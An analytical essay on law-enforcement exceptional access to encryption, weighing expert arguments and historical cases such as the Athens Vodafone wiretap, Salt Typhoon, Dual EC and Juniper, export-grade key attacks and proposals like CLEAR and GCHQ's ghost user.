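Each new feature in a program can interact with the others in ways its designers did not foresee. A general mandate would require hundreds of thousands of developers to add and test an access feature. The 2015 group gave two examples of how long mistakes can go unnoticed. A well-known protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978 had a flaw that nobody found until 1995. The Heartbleed bug, a missing check in the software that most websites used for encryption, went undetected for two years and left 17% of websites open to data theft.

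Neither example involved exceptional access. They show that encryption is already fragile, which is some reason not to complicate it, but they don't show how much more fragile exceptional access would make it. The group also had more direct evidence, since most 1990s escrow proposals turned out to have weaknesses and intruders had taken over wiretapping functions in telephone networks.

Secrecy makes access features harder to test than ordinary ones. A phone's owner will complain if the camera fails, but an access feature is designed to work without the owner noticing, so the owner won't notice when it leaks either. The 1997 group called the key owner's vigilance the first line of defence against misuse, and covert access removes that defence.

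According to Abelson and colleagues in 1998, the government's criteria for export approval covered whether authorised people could recover a key, but not whether anybody else could. The first is easier to test because a demonstration can quickly show it, while testing the second requires ruling out every attack that anyone might think of. Steven Bellovin, who worked on both reports, makes a similar point in his slides on *Keys Under Doormats*. He says that engineers might get the protocol right, but that the result would be "low-assurance" because nobody would know that it was right.

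### Locked phones

The second scenario concerns data on a phone that the police have seized. The phone encrypts its storage with a random key, then encrypts that key with a second key derived from the owner's passcode and often a number unique to the device. In 2015 the iPhone's security chip limited guesses to one every 80 milliseconds. At that rate a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes, and all one million six-digit passcodes in about 22 hours. The greater obstacle for the police was a setting that erased the phone's data after too many wrong guesses.

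Guaranteed access would require the phone to encrypt its storage key a second time, under a key held by either the manufacturer or the police. A manufacturer would need to recognise genuine requests from thousands of agencies and ensure that each response unlocked only the phone that the agency lawfully held. Giving the police their own keys raises the questions of how many keys a phone can hold and how to replace a leaked key. Officers could instead send phones to the manufacturer for unlocking, but the manufacturer would still have to guard the keys for years.

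Manufacturers already guard the keys they use to sign software updates, and a thief could do enormous harm with one. *Warning Signs* (Weitzner, 2016), a follow-up article by the 2015 group, compares these signing keys with the keys that exceptional access would require. A company uses its signing keys perhaps a dozen times a year and keeps them under its sole control, whereas agencies in many countries would probably need an access key several times a day. The more often a key is used, the more people need access to it and the more routine each request becomes.

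The argument is still much weaker for phones than for messages. Stored data is supposed to last, so there is no forward secrecy to lose, and an attacker with a stolen access key also needs the phone. Bellovin calls phones the easier problem for this reason. A working group of academics and former officials similarly concluded that access to data on phones deserved further discussion, but that access to messages in transit might not offer an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. Schneier, in *More on Law Enforcement Backdoor Demands*, quotes this conclusion and rejects it even for phones.

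### Whose police?

Everything so far assumes a single government. But Maya might live in the United States and Tom in China, using an app from a British developer. Either government could demand a copy of the session key, and it's hard to think of an escrow agent that both would trust. Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle.

Separate keys for each country don't solve the problem, because people travel with their phones. A phone from a country without a mandate would have no access key for the FBI to use, and some terrorism cases focus on foreign visitors. If border guards installed a local key on visitors' phones, they could install spyware at the same time, and American travellers would face the same treatment abroad.

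Matt Tait, who had worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested in 2016 that each phone's key be encrypted so that both the police and the manufacturer would be needed to decrypt it. A manufacturer with ethical doubts about a request could then refuse to help. The group replied in *Warning Signs* that a government would punish a company for refusing, and that Apple, which makes iPhones in China and sells many there, was much safer being unable to comply.

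In *Apple's Cloud Key Vault and Secure Law Enforcement Access* (2016), Tait objected that deciding which governments should get access is a political question, and that cryptographers have no special authority over it. Apple already answers court orders from many countries and ignores others. Tait is right that expertise in ciphers doesn't qualify anyone to judge which governments deserve access. But the decision affects security, because each additional government adds people who can use an access point and computers from which a thief can steal the means to use it. A country that demands access for itself also has little ground to object when others do.

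### A judgement about engineering

Both groups based their conclusions on long experience of designing and analysing encryption systems. Neither report proves that safe access is impossible, since a proof would have to cover designs that nobody has thought of yet. Josh Benaloh, a Microsoft cryptographer who worked on both reports, later compared exceptional access to windows that somebody can turn transparent by remote control. In an essay that circulated on the Interesting People mailing list, he called this "not impossible" but expensive. He wrote that the windows might turn clear at the wrong moment and that many people would buy fabric to cover them.

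Some of the language in the 2015 report is less careful. The group called the governments' proposals "unworkable in practice" and asked what would happen "when (not if)" critical keys leaked. US Attorney General William Barr attacked this kind of certainty in a July 2019 speech, complaining of "dogmatic pronouncements that lawful access simply cannot be done", as PBS's *U.S. attorney general says encryption on digital devices creates security risk* (2019) reported. Barr argued that because every product has some vulnerabilities, critics should ask whether access makes a product materially less safe, not whether it adds any risk at all. He thought society should clearly prefer 99% protection against cyber threats with 80% of the access that police want to 99.5% protection with no access.

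Lin (2019), in *William Barr Says One New and Important Thing That Changes the Policy*, called this a huge leap forward in the debate because he could not recall the Justice Department previously accepting weaker security in return for access. Schneier (2019), in *Attorney General William Barr on Encryption Policy*, also read it as an admission. Tsai (2019), in a post with the same title, was less impressed because Barr had also promised access "without materially weakening" encryption.

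Barr was asking the right kind of question, but his illustrative percentages show how a small-sounding difference can mislead. Going from 99.5% to 99% doubles the failures. If the figures meant the share of users who escape harm, a service with a billion users would have ten million victims instead of five million. An average also describes escrow badly, because an escrow key may do no harm for years and then expose everybody at once.

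The experts asked about "unacceptable" risk, so it isn't quite fair to say they demanded zero risk. In 1998 they left the weighing of costs and benefits to policymakers and the market. But they never said how much risk would be acceptable. Their finding that key recovery is "inherently less secure" would hold for any system with an extra way in, however well guarded. The case against a mandate depends on how large the added risk is, and neither report estimates it. The computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum made much the same objection in 2019, writing that nobody had shown that every useful form of access creates unacceptable risk (quoted in Monteiro 2026, *Security Is Not Enough*).

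The experts say they cannot estimate the risk of a system that nobody has specified. They asked governments for detailed requirements in 2015, and a year later they still found Comey's request "sparse on operational details". His successor, Christopher Wray, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein then called for "responsible encryption". According to SecurityWeek, Pfefferkorn compared the two officials' statements and found that the only technical requirement both clearly wanted was some form of key escrow, but that they differed on the specifics.

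The objection that the proposals are too vague to approve is a good answer to governments, which could have paid engineers to write a specification. But the vagueness also limits what the experts can claim, because they can't condemn an unspecified design with much confidence. The burden of proof should still fall on the governments, since they want to change products that billions of people already rely on.

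The answer works less well against Tait, who did sketch a design. He proposed adapting the sealed hardware that protects Apple's backups and dividing the keys among several organisations, and he called the claim that nobody can build secure access "deeply disingenuous". He added that police hacking, the usual alternative, is far more dangerous. The 2015 group replied in *Exceptional Access* (Landau, 2016) that a state could coerce a technician or force Apple to hand over one of the devices, and asked Tait for enough detail to evaluate the scheme. By then the two sides were arguing less about cryptography than about whether companies and their staff could withstand a determined government. No design has settled the dispute since, and Monteiro finds that researchers on both sides, including some who design access systems, agree that none is ready for the billions of people who own smartphones.

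## Wiretap systems and deliberate weaknesses that outsiders exploited

No Western government has run key escrow for a popular messenger or smartphone, so there is no record of how often such a system leaks. The closest evidence comes from other cases where governments weakened or opened up communications. Laws made telephone carriers build wiretapping into their networks. American export rules made software companies ship weak encryption in the 1990s. NIST approved a random-number generator designed by the NSA, and anyone who had chosen its constants could predict its output. All three have since had break-ins or serious flaws, though the evidence often supports a narrower conclusion than people draw from it.

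### How a carrier taps a phone

In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to build wiretapping functions, known as lawful interception, into their networks. *An Architecture for Security and Privacy in Mobile Communications* lists four things a carrier must be able to do: quickly isolate the content of a target's communications, quickly isolate information about their origin and destination, deliver both to an agency at a location outside the carrier's premises, and do all this without the target noticing or compromising the privacy and security of anyone else's communications.

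In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the law to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. Carriers can build their own interception system, buy one from their equipment maker or rely on a third party, according to Nextgov/FCW's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say*.

The parts of such a system appear in a draft from the network equipment maker Cisco, Baker's (2003) *Architecture for Lawful Intercept*. A tap on Maya's phone would work roughly like this:

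1. The agency gives the carrier a court order for Maya's number.
2. An employee of the carrier enters the number, the end date and the agency's delivery address into the administration function, the software that manages taps.
3. The administration function passes the request to a mediation device, which tells the switch or router handling Maya's traffic to start copying it.
4. When Maya calls Tom, the network connects them as usual. It also sends the mediation device a copy of the conversation and a separate record of who called whom and when.
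5. The mediation device converts both into a standard format and sends them to the agency, which stores them.

CALEA requires a carrier employee to take part in activating each tap on the carrier's premises, so the police can't switch one on from their own offices. It doesn't require carriers to decrypt messages for which they have no key. A wiretap function copies whatever the network carries, encrypted or not, so it isn't exceptional access in the strict sense. But like an escrow system, it can be used on any customer without their knowledge.

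### Vodafone Greece, 2004 to 2005

The best-documented abuse of a wiretap function happened in Athens. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed it from hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

Vodafone Greece used telephone switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson, whose interception system had two parts. One part, inside the switch, copied tapped calls and sent the copies to a police line. The other was management software in which staff entered warrants. Each part kept its own list of taps, so an auditor could compare the lists to find taps that had no warrant. Vodafone had not bought the management software, but a general upgrade in early 2003 included the part inside the switch, which left the company with a working wiretap function and no tool for supervising it.

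Between 4 and 10 August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three of Vodafone's exchanges. They installed it in a fourth in October. The software changed 29 of a switch's roughly 1,760 blocks of code while the switch kept running. When a target made or received a call, the software used Ericsson's copying function to duplicate the call to one of 14 mobile phones the intruders had registered.

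To avoid detection, the intruders' software kept the list of tapped numbers in its own area of memory and left itself out when technicians listed the running programs. It also made the switch stop logging and accept wiretap commands if somebody typed a harmless command followed by six spaces.

The intruders exposed themselves by accident on 24 January 2005, when an update to their software stopped some text messages from reaching customers. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson found the tapped phone numbers in a routine copy of the switch's memory, rebuilt about 6,500 lines of the intruders' code, and warned Vodafone on 4 March. Vodafone's chief executive had the software removed four days later, which almost certainly alerted whoever was listening.

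About 100 phones were on the list. They belonged to the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior officials, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings. Abelson and colleagues say the tapping lasted ten months, but the timeline in *The Athens Affair* gives about seven, from the second week of August to 4 March.

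It is still unclear how the intruders got in. They may have had help inside Vodafone or worked remotely. Vodafone kept the switches' transaction logs for only five days, wiped other access logs during an upgrade in July 2005, and destroyed one exchange's visitors' book when its retention period ran out. The Greek privacy authority fined the company €76 million. A Greek prosecutor later issued an arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent, according to a headline listed by Darknet Diaries.

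The intruders first gained control of the switches by other means and then abused the wiretap function. With that much control and skill, they could perhaps have written their own code to copy calls, but Ericsson's function saved them the work. The management software, whose audit would most easily have exposed them, was also missing.

Bellovin and Blaze cite the Athens case as evidence that CALEA made wiretapping "easier for everyone, not just law enforcement". The link to CALEA is indirect. The American law did not apply in Greece, and the Greek decree setting out interception procedures took effect two days after Vodafone removed the rogue software. The interception function was probably there because Ericsson sold similar software in many countries. If so, Greek officials faced a risk that other countries' laws had created.

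### Telecom Italia: insiders, but probably not wiretaps

Abelson and colleagues also write that insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, politicians and journalists. Their only source is an article in the newspaper La Repubblica, and other evidence suggests that most of what happened was not wiretapping of this kind.

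*Telecom Italia wiretapping scandal* (2006), by the European digital rights group EDRi, reports evidence of illegal wiretapping at the company. Giuliano Tavaroli, its former head of security, had held the post through which all authorised wiretap requests passed. Magistrates found a huge archive of files on prominent Italians, apparently including some wiretaps, on the computers of a private detective, Emanuele Cipriani. EDRi adds that an internal investigation had found flaws in the company's machines for legal wiretaps that made it technically possible to listen without leaving a trace.

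Telecom Italia denied this before the Italian Senate. In July 2006 an executive, Riccardo Perissich, testified that the company only connected tapped lines to listening rooms at the prosecutors' offices, and that no employee could hear customers' calls (Senato della Repubblica, *Indagine conoscitiva sul fenomeno delle intercettazioni telefoniche*, 2006). In October the new chairman, Guido Rossi, said that a Milan judge's 344-page order in the case attributed no interception to the company or any of its employees, including Tavaroli (Senato della Repubblica, transcript of that session). Rossi had an obvious interest in saying so, but he urged the senators to read the order, which was freely available online, so a false statement would have been easy to expose.

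The company did admit that its call records had leaked. Its mobile division used a program called Radar to search customers' records for signs of fraud, and kept poor logs of who used it. Blitz Quotidiano reported that one investigation began with a divorce case in Rome, in which a wife confronted her husband with calls she could only have known about from his phone records. Somebody had obtained them through a flaw in Radar. A Milan court later convicted seven people of compiling illegal dossiers on politicians, bankers, journalists and footballers, according to Blitz Quotidiano. Tavaroli had already accepted a sentence of four years and two months.

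The evidence best supports the conclusion that insiders misused a database of valuable information. No wiretap law required Radar, and a phone company would keep call records for billing anyway. The figure of 6,000 wiretapped people is too poorly supported to be strong evidence in the argument about access points.

One detail even favours the governments' side. Rossi told the Senate that only two known leaks of call records had started among the staff who served the courts. Slightly more than ten, over four years, had started in sales and customer service, whose databases held less. A small unit with good logs may guard sensitive data better than a large company guards its ordinary records. (These are the company's own figures, though, and they cover only leaks that somebody noticed.)

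### Flaws in the wiretap interface

Cisco published its interception design in 2004 in Baker, Foster and Sharp's *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks*. Six years later Tom Cross, a security researcher at IBM, told a conference that he had found six weaknesses in it. Route Fifty's *Lawful wiretap interfaces are vulnerable to unlawful exploits* (2010) reported that none was very serious by itself, but that together they could let a criminal wiretap internet traffic.

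Cisco's routers accepted wiretap requests through a standard protocol for managing network equipment. Each request carried a code computed with a secret key, so that the router could recognise genuine requests. But in older versions of the software, the sender could shorten the code to a single byte. An attacker who knew a valid username could then try all 256 possible values in moments, without knowing the key. This was the same kind of mistake as Clipper's 16-bit checksum, but far worse. The attacker could then make the router send an unencrypted copy of someone's traffic to any address, and the design included no audit trail that would reveal the tap.

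In this case, attackers would have got in through the access point itself. Cisco said it had corrected the problems in its products. There is no report of anyone using the attack, although Abelson and colleagues say that several European carriers had installed insecure versions. Cross had picked Cisco because, as far as he knew, it was the only company to have published its design, which left outsiders no way to judge the others.

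Abelson and colleagues report that the NSA found security problems in every wiretap-compliant telephone switch submitted to it for testing. Their source is Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, who told one of them this privately in 2011. They don't say how many switches the NSA tested, how serious the problems were, or whether the wiretap functions had caused them. Switches without those functions might have had just as many problems.

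Researchers have also found ways for targets to escape a tap. Sherr, Shah and colleagues (2009), in *Can They Hear Me Now?*, showed that a target could flood the link between the switch and the police with meaningless signals, making the police lose call records and even call content. Like Blaze's attack on Clipper, this defeats the surveillance without exposing anyone else. Bates, Butler and colleagues, in *Accountable Wiretapping*, note that engineers often built CALEA systems assuming that targets would not try to evade them and that operators were trustworthy. The second assumption is more worrying for everyone else, because a dishonest operator can tap people not named in any court order.

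### Salt Typhoon: what officials confirmed

In early October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had penetrated AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The group had possibly spent months inside the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor*, wrote that the hackers "might have accessed" those systems and guessed that they had come through an intermediary company. The EFF (2024) wrote that the hackers had apparently compromised the path built for the police. In March EPIC (2025) wrote without qualification that the hack had succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA required.

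On 13 November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that Chinese-affiliated hackers had compromised several telecommunications companies. According to the statement, the hackers had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from American law enforcement. The White House later said that nine American carriers were affected.

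The statement confirms that the hackers took wiretap-related data, but not that they entered through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to anyone. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries published technical advice on a group of Chinese hackers whose activity overlaps with Salt Typhoon's. According to the agencies, the hackers had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws in routers and similar equipment, and once inside they could copy traffic with the routers' ordinary diagnostic features. They would not have needed the wiretap function to copy that traffic.

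The joint statement lists the thefts of private communications and wiretap data separately and does not connect them. Press accounts make a stronger claim, which may be true. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* says that the breach, which included lawful-interception systems, let the group target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign.

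The public evidence suggests that the hackers got in by other means and found the wiretap data once they were inside, so it does not support EPIC's claim about how they entered. But the wiretap systems did make the breach worse. A carrier has a list of the people American investigators are watching only because it carries out their taps. For a foreign intelligence service, that list may be the most valuable thing on the network, because it could show which of the service's spies the FBI had discovered.

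Observers disagreed about what to do next. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who co-wrote the 2015 report, asked why hostile states would not attack such systems. John Ackerly, a former White House technology official who now runs a data security company, wanted clearer and stricter security standards for wiretap systems. The evidence supports Ackerly's position, because the hackers relied on known flaws and carriers that had installed the available updates would have been much harder to enter. But thirty years after CALEA passed, it still set no minimum cybersecurity standards for the carriers it covered, according to Crystal Morin, a security strategist quoted by Nextgov/FCW. The FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception, but it withdrew the ruling that November after industry groups objected.

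American officials also advised people to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which protects messages even from someone who controls a carrier's routers. Under key escrow, this protection would have failed if the hackers had the escrow agent's key.

### The FBI's own surveillance records

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on one of its own networks. The network was unclassified but held the results of surveillance orders and personal information about people under investigation, according to a notice to Congress quoted in Paganini's *FBI probing intrusion into a system managing sensitive surveillance information* (2026). The surveillance included pen registers and trap-and-trace orders, which record the numbers a phone calls and the numbers that call it, but not the conversations. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'*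 (2026) reports that the FBI also used the affected networks to manage wiretaps. Federal law requires an agency to notify Congress of a "major incident".

The FBI said the intruders gained access through a third party, and Paganini reports that they exploited the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider. Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the intruders exposed phone numbers the FBI was monitoring. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm it.

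This network was valuable for the data it held, not as a way into anyone's phone. Any police force that wiretaps people has to store the results somewhere, whether or not the law makes carriers build in a wiretapping capability. The same applies to Google's database of surveillance targets, which Chinese hackers had searched some years earlier, according to Abelson and colleagues.

The FBI breach matters more for deciding who should hold escrow keys. A government that proposed to hold them would have to explain why it could protect the keys when it had failed to protect its list of targets. It might propose storing them on classified or offline machines, but offline storage would make it hard to give police the rapid access they want.

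### Dual EC: a generator with a secret

Encryption depends on random numbers. An eavesdropper who can predict the secret number that Maya's phone picks for a Diffie–Hellman exchange can compute the session key and read everything encrypted with it. Computers usually produce such numbers with a generator, which computes an output from a secret value called the state and then replaces the state with a new one.

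In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed. It uses two public constants, P and Q. Q turns the current state into the output, and P turns the same state into the next state. The standard gave values for both but did not show how the NSA had chosen them.

The toy numbers from the Diffie–Hellman example show why that matters. Let Q be 5 and P be 10, and divide everything by 23 and keep the remainder. If the state is 7, the generator gives these results:

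$$\text{output} = 5^7 \bmod 23 = 17, \qquad \text{next state} = 10^7 \bmod 23 = 14$$

An eavesdropper sees only the 17. With realistically large numbers, nobody could work back from it to the 7. But suppose the designer picked 10 because it is the remainder when $5^3$ is divided by 23, and remembers the 3. The designer raises 17 to the power 3, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 14, which is the next state. From then on the designer can predict every number the generator produces, starting with the remainder of $5^{14}$, which is 13.

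The real Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders, but the trick is the same. If the state is $s$, the output comes from the point $sQ$ and the next state from the point $sP$. Somebody who knows a number $d$ such that $P = dQ$ can compute

$$d\,(sQ) = s\,(dQ) = sP$$

and so get the next state from a single output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two researchers at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007. They did not claim that the NSA had kept such a number, and nobody has publicly proved that it did. In 2013 newspapers drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the agency had worked to weaken a standard from 2006. NIST then advised against Dual EC and dropped it in 2014.

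Juniper Networks had meanwhile used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and governments bought to connect their offices over encrypted links. Juniper thought it had avoided the danger by choosing its own Q and feeding Dual EC's output into a second generator, which should have hidden that output. But Stephen Checkoway and colleagues later found a programming error that made the firewall skip the second generator and send Dual EC's output directly onto the network.

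In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and exploited this:

1. They picked a secret number $d$ and computed a new Q to match, so that $P = dQ$. They put it in place of Juniper's Q.
2. Juniper shipped the altered software to its customers as a normal update.
3. To open an encrypted link, a customer's firewall sent the other side a random number that anyone on the network could see. This number came from Dual EC.
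4. It contained 30 of the 32 bytes that an eavesdropper needed. The eavesdropper could try all 65,536 values of the missing two bytes, apply $d$ to each, and use further output to check which one was right.
5. The eavesdropper then knew the generator's state and could compute the secret number that the firewall used in its Diffie–Hellman exchange, and with it the session key.

Anyone with $d$ could do this to recorded traffic years later, without touching the customer's network. Forward secrecy did not help, because the eavesdropper could recompute the secrets the firewall had deleted. Juniper discovered the change in December 2015, more than three years after it was made. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators had blamed hackers working for the Chinese government. It is not publicly known whose traffic the intruders read.

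Once the intruders had broken into Juniper, they could use the access point to get into its customers' traffic. They replaced the original Q with one whose secret they held, so they did not need to steal the original secret, if anyone had it. A key escrow system would face the same danger, because every phone would contain the escrow agent's public key. An intruder who replaced that key in a software update could read the messages of everybody who installed the update, even if the agent's private key remained secure.

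Intruders who can alter a company's source code can also do harm without Dual EC. Juniper found a second piece of unauthorised code, a hidden password that let anyone who knew it log in to a firewall as an administrator. But a login can leave traces, and the changed constant gave the intruders a method that was much harder to detect. It is also very hard for a reviewer to notice that one random-looking number has replaced another.

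### Export-grade keys

In the 1990s, American export rules limited exported web browsers and servers to 40-bit symmetric keys and 512-bit keys for RSA, the most common public-key cipher. (An RSA key has to be much longer than a symmetric key to be equally strong.) Software makers added these "export-grade" options to the protocol that protects web traffic, and the options stayed after the government relaxed the rules.

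In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Suppose Maya's browser asks her bank's server for a strong RSA key. An attacker on the same café network changes the request to ask for an export-grade key, and the server, which still supports this option, sends a 512-bit key. Maya's browser should reject a weak key it never asked for, but several popular browsers had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker then needs the matching private key, which took the researchers about seven hours and $100 of rented computing power to find. Many servers kept using the same weak key until they were restarted, so the attacker could find the private key once and then attack many connections. More than a third of websites with valid security certificates still offered the weak keys.

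Logjam, which some of the same researchers announced two months later, attacked export-grade Diffie–Hellman and did not need a bug in the browser. In this exchange, both sides use a public prime number like the 23 in the toy example, but 512 bits long. Most of the computation needed to break such an exchange depends only on the prime, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. The researchers spent about a week of heavy computing on that prime and could then break individual connections in roughly a minute. This exposed about 7% of the million most popular websites.

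Attackers could exploit the deliberate weakness itself, although neither attack has a publicly known victim. Abelson and colleagues cite such flaws as a warning about new mandates. They explain that website operators hesitate to switch off old options for fear of losing the few customers who still use old software. The flaws are good evidence that a weakness can outlive the policy behind it by fifteen years, but little evidence about whether a government could protect an escrow key. An escrow system gives access to whoever holds the key, while anyone with enough computing power could break export-grade encryption, and by 2015 that computing power cost $100.

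### What the record leaves out

Abelson and colleagues describe the known abuses of wiretap systems as "a small but troubling number of cases". That is fair, but the cases aren't enough to estimate how likely a wiretap system is to fail, because two kinds of information are missing.

Nobody reports the wiretap systems that work, so the known breaches don't show how often these systems fail. Telecom Italia alone set up taps on 53,664 lines in 2005, according to the Senato della Repubblica transcript, and American carriers have had CALEA functions since the 1990s. But the number of taps is the wrong basis for a failure rate, because a wiretap function is at risk every day it exists, whether or not the police are using it. Calculating the rate would require the number of systems in the world and the years each has been running, and nobody seems to have published those figures.

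Break-ins that nobody noticed are missing too. The Athens intruders would probably have stayed hidden for longer if they had left their software alone in January 2005. On 11 February, three weeks before Ericsson identified the software, a routine upgrade erased it from one of the four exchanges. If the other exchanges had received the same upgrade before Ericsson looked, the evidence in them might have been erased as well. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that blaming the carrier encourages it to "brush incidents under the carpet".

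If investigators discover a fraction $f$ of all break-ins and know of $k$, the true number is about $k/f$. Three known cases would mean six in total if they catch half, and 300 if they catch one in a hundred. Nobody knows $f$, but it is probably low for skilled intruders, who are also the most likely to want this access.

There are also fewer known cases than there seem to be, because writers keep citing the same ones. Abelson and colleagues, the EFF, and Bellovin and Blaze all cite Athens, which is a very good example but was a single break-in at one company more than twenty years ago.

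It is also unclear how far experience with telephone carriers applies to encrypted apps and phones. Abelson and colleagues expect a general mandate to go worse, because carriers use similar equipment and are more likely than app developers to have the staff to maintain it. They are probably right about small developers. But Apple and Google would almost certainly guard an access key better than Vodafone Greece guarded its switches in 2004, and a government could limit its mandate to companies of that size.

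## Designs meant to make access safe, and the objections to them

Ray Ozzie, the inventor of Lotus Notes and a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, had often heard that safe access was virtually impossible, which he said "kind of bothers me", according to Columbia Engineering. He thought engineers could find a solution if they tried hard enough, and in 2017 he began showing experts CLEAR, his design for access to locked phones. Other researchers have published designs for phones and for messages. Most of them add a safeguard that plain key escrow lacks, such as a high cost for every use or a public record of each use.

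### Phones that the police have seized

Matthew Green explains CLEAR on his blog, in posts collected under the heading *On Ghost Users and Messaging Backdoors*. Police would open Maya's phone like this:

1. Before making the phone, the manufacturer generates a pair of keys. It puts the public key in the phone and locks the private key in a vault.
2. When Maya sets a passcode, the phone encrypts a code that can unlock it with the manufacturer's public key, and stores the result.
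3. Police seize the phone, get a court order and put the phone into a recovery mode. It displays the encrypted code, perhaps as a barcode.
4. The police send the encrypted code to the manufacturer, which checks the request, decrypts the code in the vault and sends it back.
5. The police enter the code. The phone opens, but a chip inside it blows several fuses, and the phone can never again change its storage or connect to a network.

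This protects Maya better than ordinary escrow because a thief who steals the vault key still needs her phone, and she will notice if it stops working for good. Ozzie also suggested changing the vault keys from time to time so the system could recover from a theft.

Green had two main objections. The first was that a few keys in Apple's vault would open about a billion devices, and makers of cheap phones would have to guard their own vaults just as well on thinner profits. The second was that the design needs a chip nobody can tamper with. Apple had put a chip with a similar job in its phones since 2013, to limit passcode guesses, but by 2018 two companies, Cellebrite and Grayshift, were selling police a way to bypass it.

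Eran Tromer found a more specific problem at a meeting in January 2018. Criminals who have stolen Maya's phone copy its encrypted code onto a second, doctored phone and arrange for the police to seize that one. The police get a court order for the doctored phone and send the code to the manufacturer, which decrypts it in good faith. When the police enter the decrypted code, the doctored phone sends it to the criminals, who use it to unlock Maya's phone. Bellovin, who was at the meeting, was more surprised by how long the flaw had gone unnoticed than by the flaw itself. He writes in *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018) that several well-known cryptographers had heard the scheme the previous May and missed it.

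A reliable way to check which phone the police are holding would stop this attack. Ozzie's (2020) patent, *Providing low risk exceptional access with verification of device possession*, includes such a check in its title. The patent also covers messages and live communications, where its best safeguard is missing because the police have no device to hold.

Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*, called CLEAR "a sketch of an idea, not a fully fledged proposal". They expected many countries to demand unlocking centres within their own borders, which would raise the question of where to keep the vendor's keys. They thought a safe version was possible but not plausible, and that it would be foolish to legislate on the basis of a sketch.

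In *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), the computer scientist Stefan Savage tried to avoid the need for a vault key. He proposed that the phone copy its passcode into a component that its own software can write to but not read. The manufacturer has to authorise access to each phone separately, and police can extract the passcode only after holding the phone for a long time, so a border guard who had it for ten minutes would get nothing.

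Savage's scheme has no master key, so one theft does not open every phone. It therefore weakens the fourth step of the argument against access more than CLEAR does, though the manufacturer still has to guard whatever it uses to authorise requests. Wagner, Matzutt and Henze (2026) raise two practical objections in *SELDOM*. Phones with the special hardware would take years to become common, and a suspect can keep files in a separately encrypted container that the passcode does not open. The second objection also applies to CLEAR.

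### The keys that vendors already guard

Supporters of escrow have a good reply to worries about the vault. Companies already guard the keys they use to sign updates, and if a company can guard that kind of key, it should be able to guard an escrow key too. A thief with Apple's signing key could disguise spyware as a genuine update, yet people install updates every month without thinking about it. SecurityWeek's *The Argument Against a Mobile Device Backdoor for Government* reported that Deputy Attorney General Rosenstein used this argument.

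Pfefferkorn answered, as the 2015 group had, that an access key would be used far more often than a signing key. Green expected thousands of police requests a month. If there were 3,000 a month, staff would use the access key 36,000 times a year, while the group estimated about a dozen uses a year for a signing key.

But heavy use does not by itself make a key unsafe. Errata Security (2018), a security blog, compares CLEAR with Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Let's Encrypt signs hundreds of thousands of certificates with a key kept in a vault. Instead of stealing the key, attackers spoof the internet's naming system, which Let's Encrypt uses to check who controls a website, and get a false certificate signed with the genuine key. By the same reasoning, the weakest part of an access system may be the step where staff decide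 whether a court order is real.

A more important difference is that misuse of a stolen signing key is easier to detect than misuse of a stolen decryption key. Somebody who misuses a signing key has to release something signed with it, such as a false certificate or a malicious program. Researchers can find it, and the company can then cancel the key. A thief with a decryption key can decrypt copied data in private and leave no trace, as Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer point out in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*. The Cato Institute makes the same distinction. Detection can still be slow. Juniper's customers ran altered software for three years before anyone noticed.

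The reply therefore works better for phones, where CLEAR disables every device that somebody opens, than for messages.

### A silent participant

In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ proposed a way to read messages without an escrow key. They published few details, but Green discussed the idea with both of them. It takes advantage of the directory from which phones fetch each other's keys. If the police want to follow Maya's chat with Tom, it would work roughly as follows:

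1. The government orders the messaging company to cooperate.
2. The company's server adds a police device to the chat, as if Maya had bought a second phone.
3. Tom's phone fetches the list of keys and encrypts each message for every device on it, including the police device.
4. The apps on Maya's and Tom's phones hide the notice that would normally announce a new participant.

Critics call the police device a "ghost user". The company stores no copies of session keys, so there are none to steal, and the police cannot read messages sent before they joined the conversation. An intruder who controlled the system for 30 days could read 30 days of messages, whereas an escrow key might expose three years of them.

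However, the function that adds ghosts is an access point. It resembles the copying function in Ericsson's switches, which intruders used to tap the Greek prime minister's phone. The fourth step also requires a change to the app on everyone's phone. A company cannot send the change only to criminals, and if it could, the police would not need the ghost.

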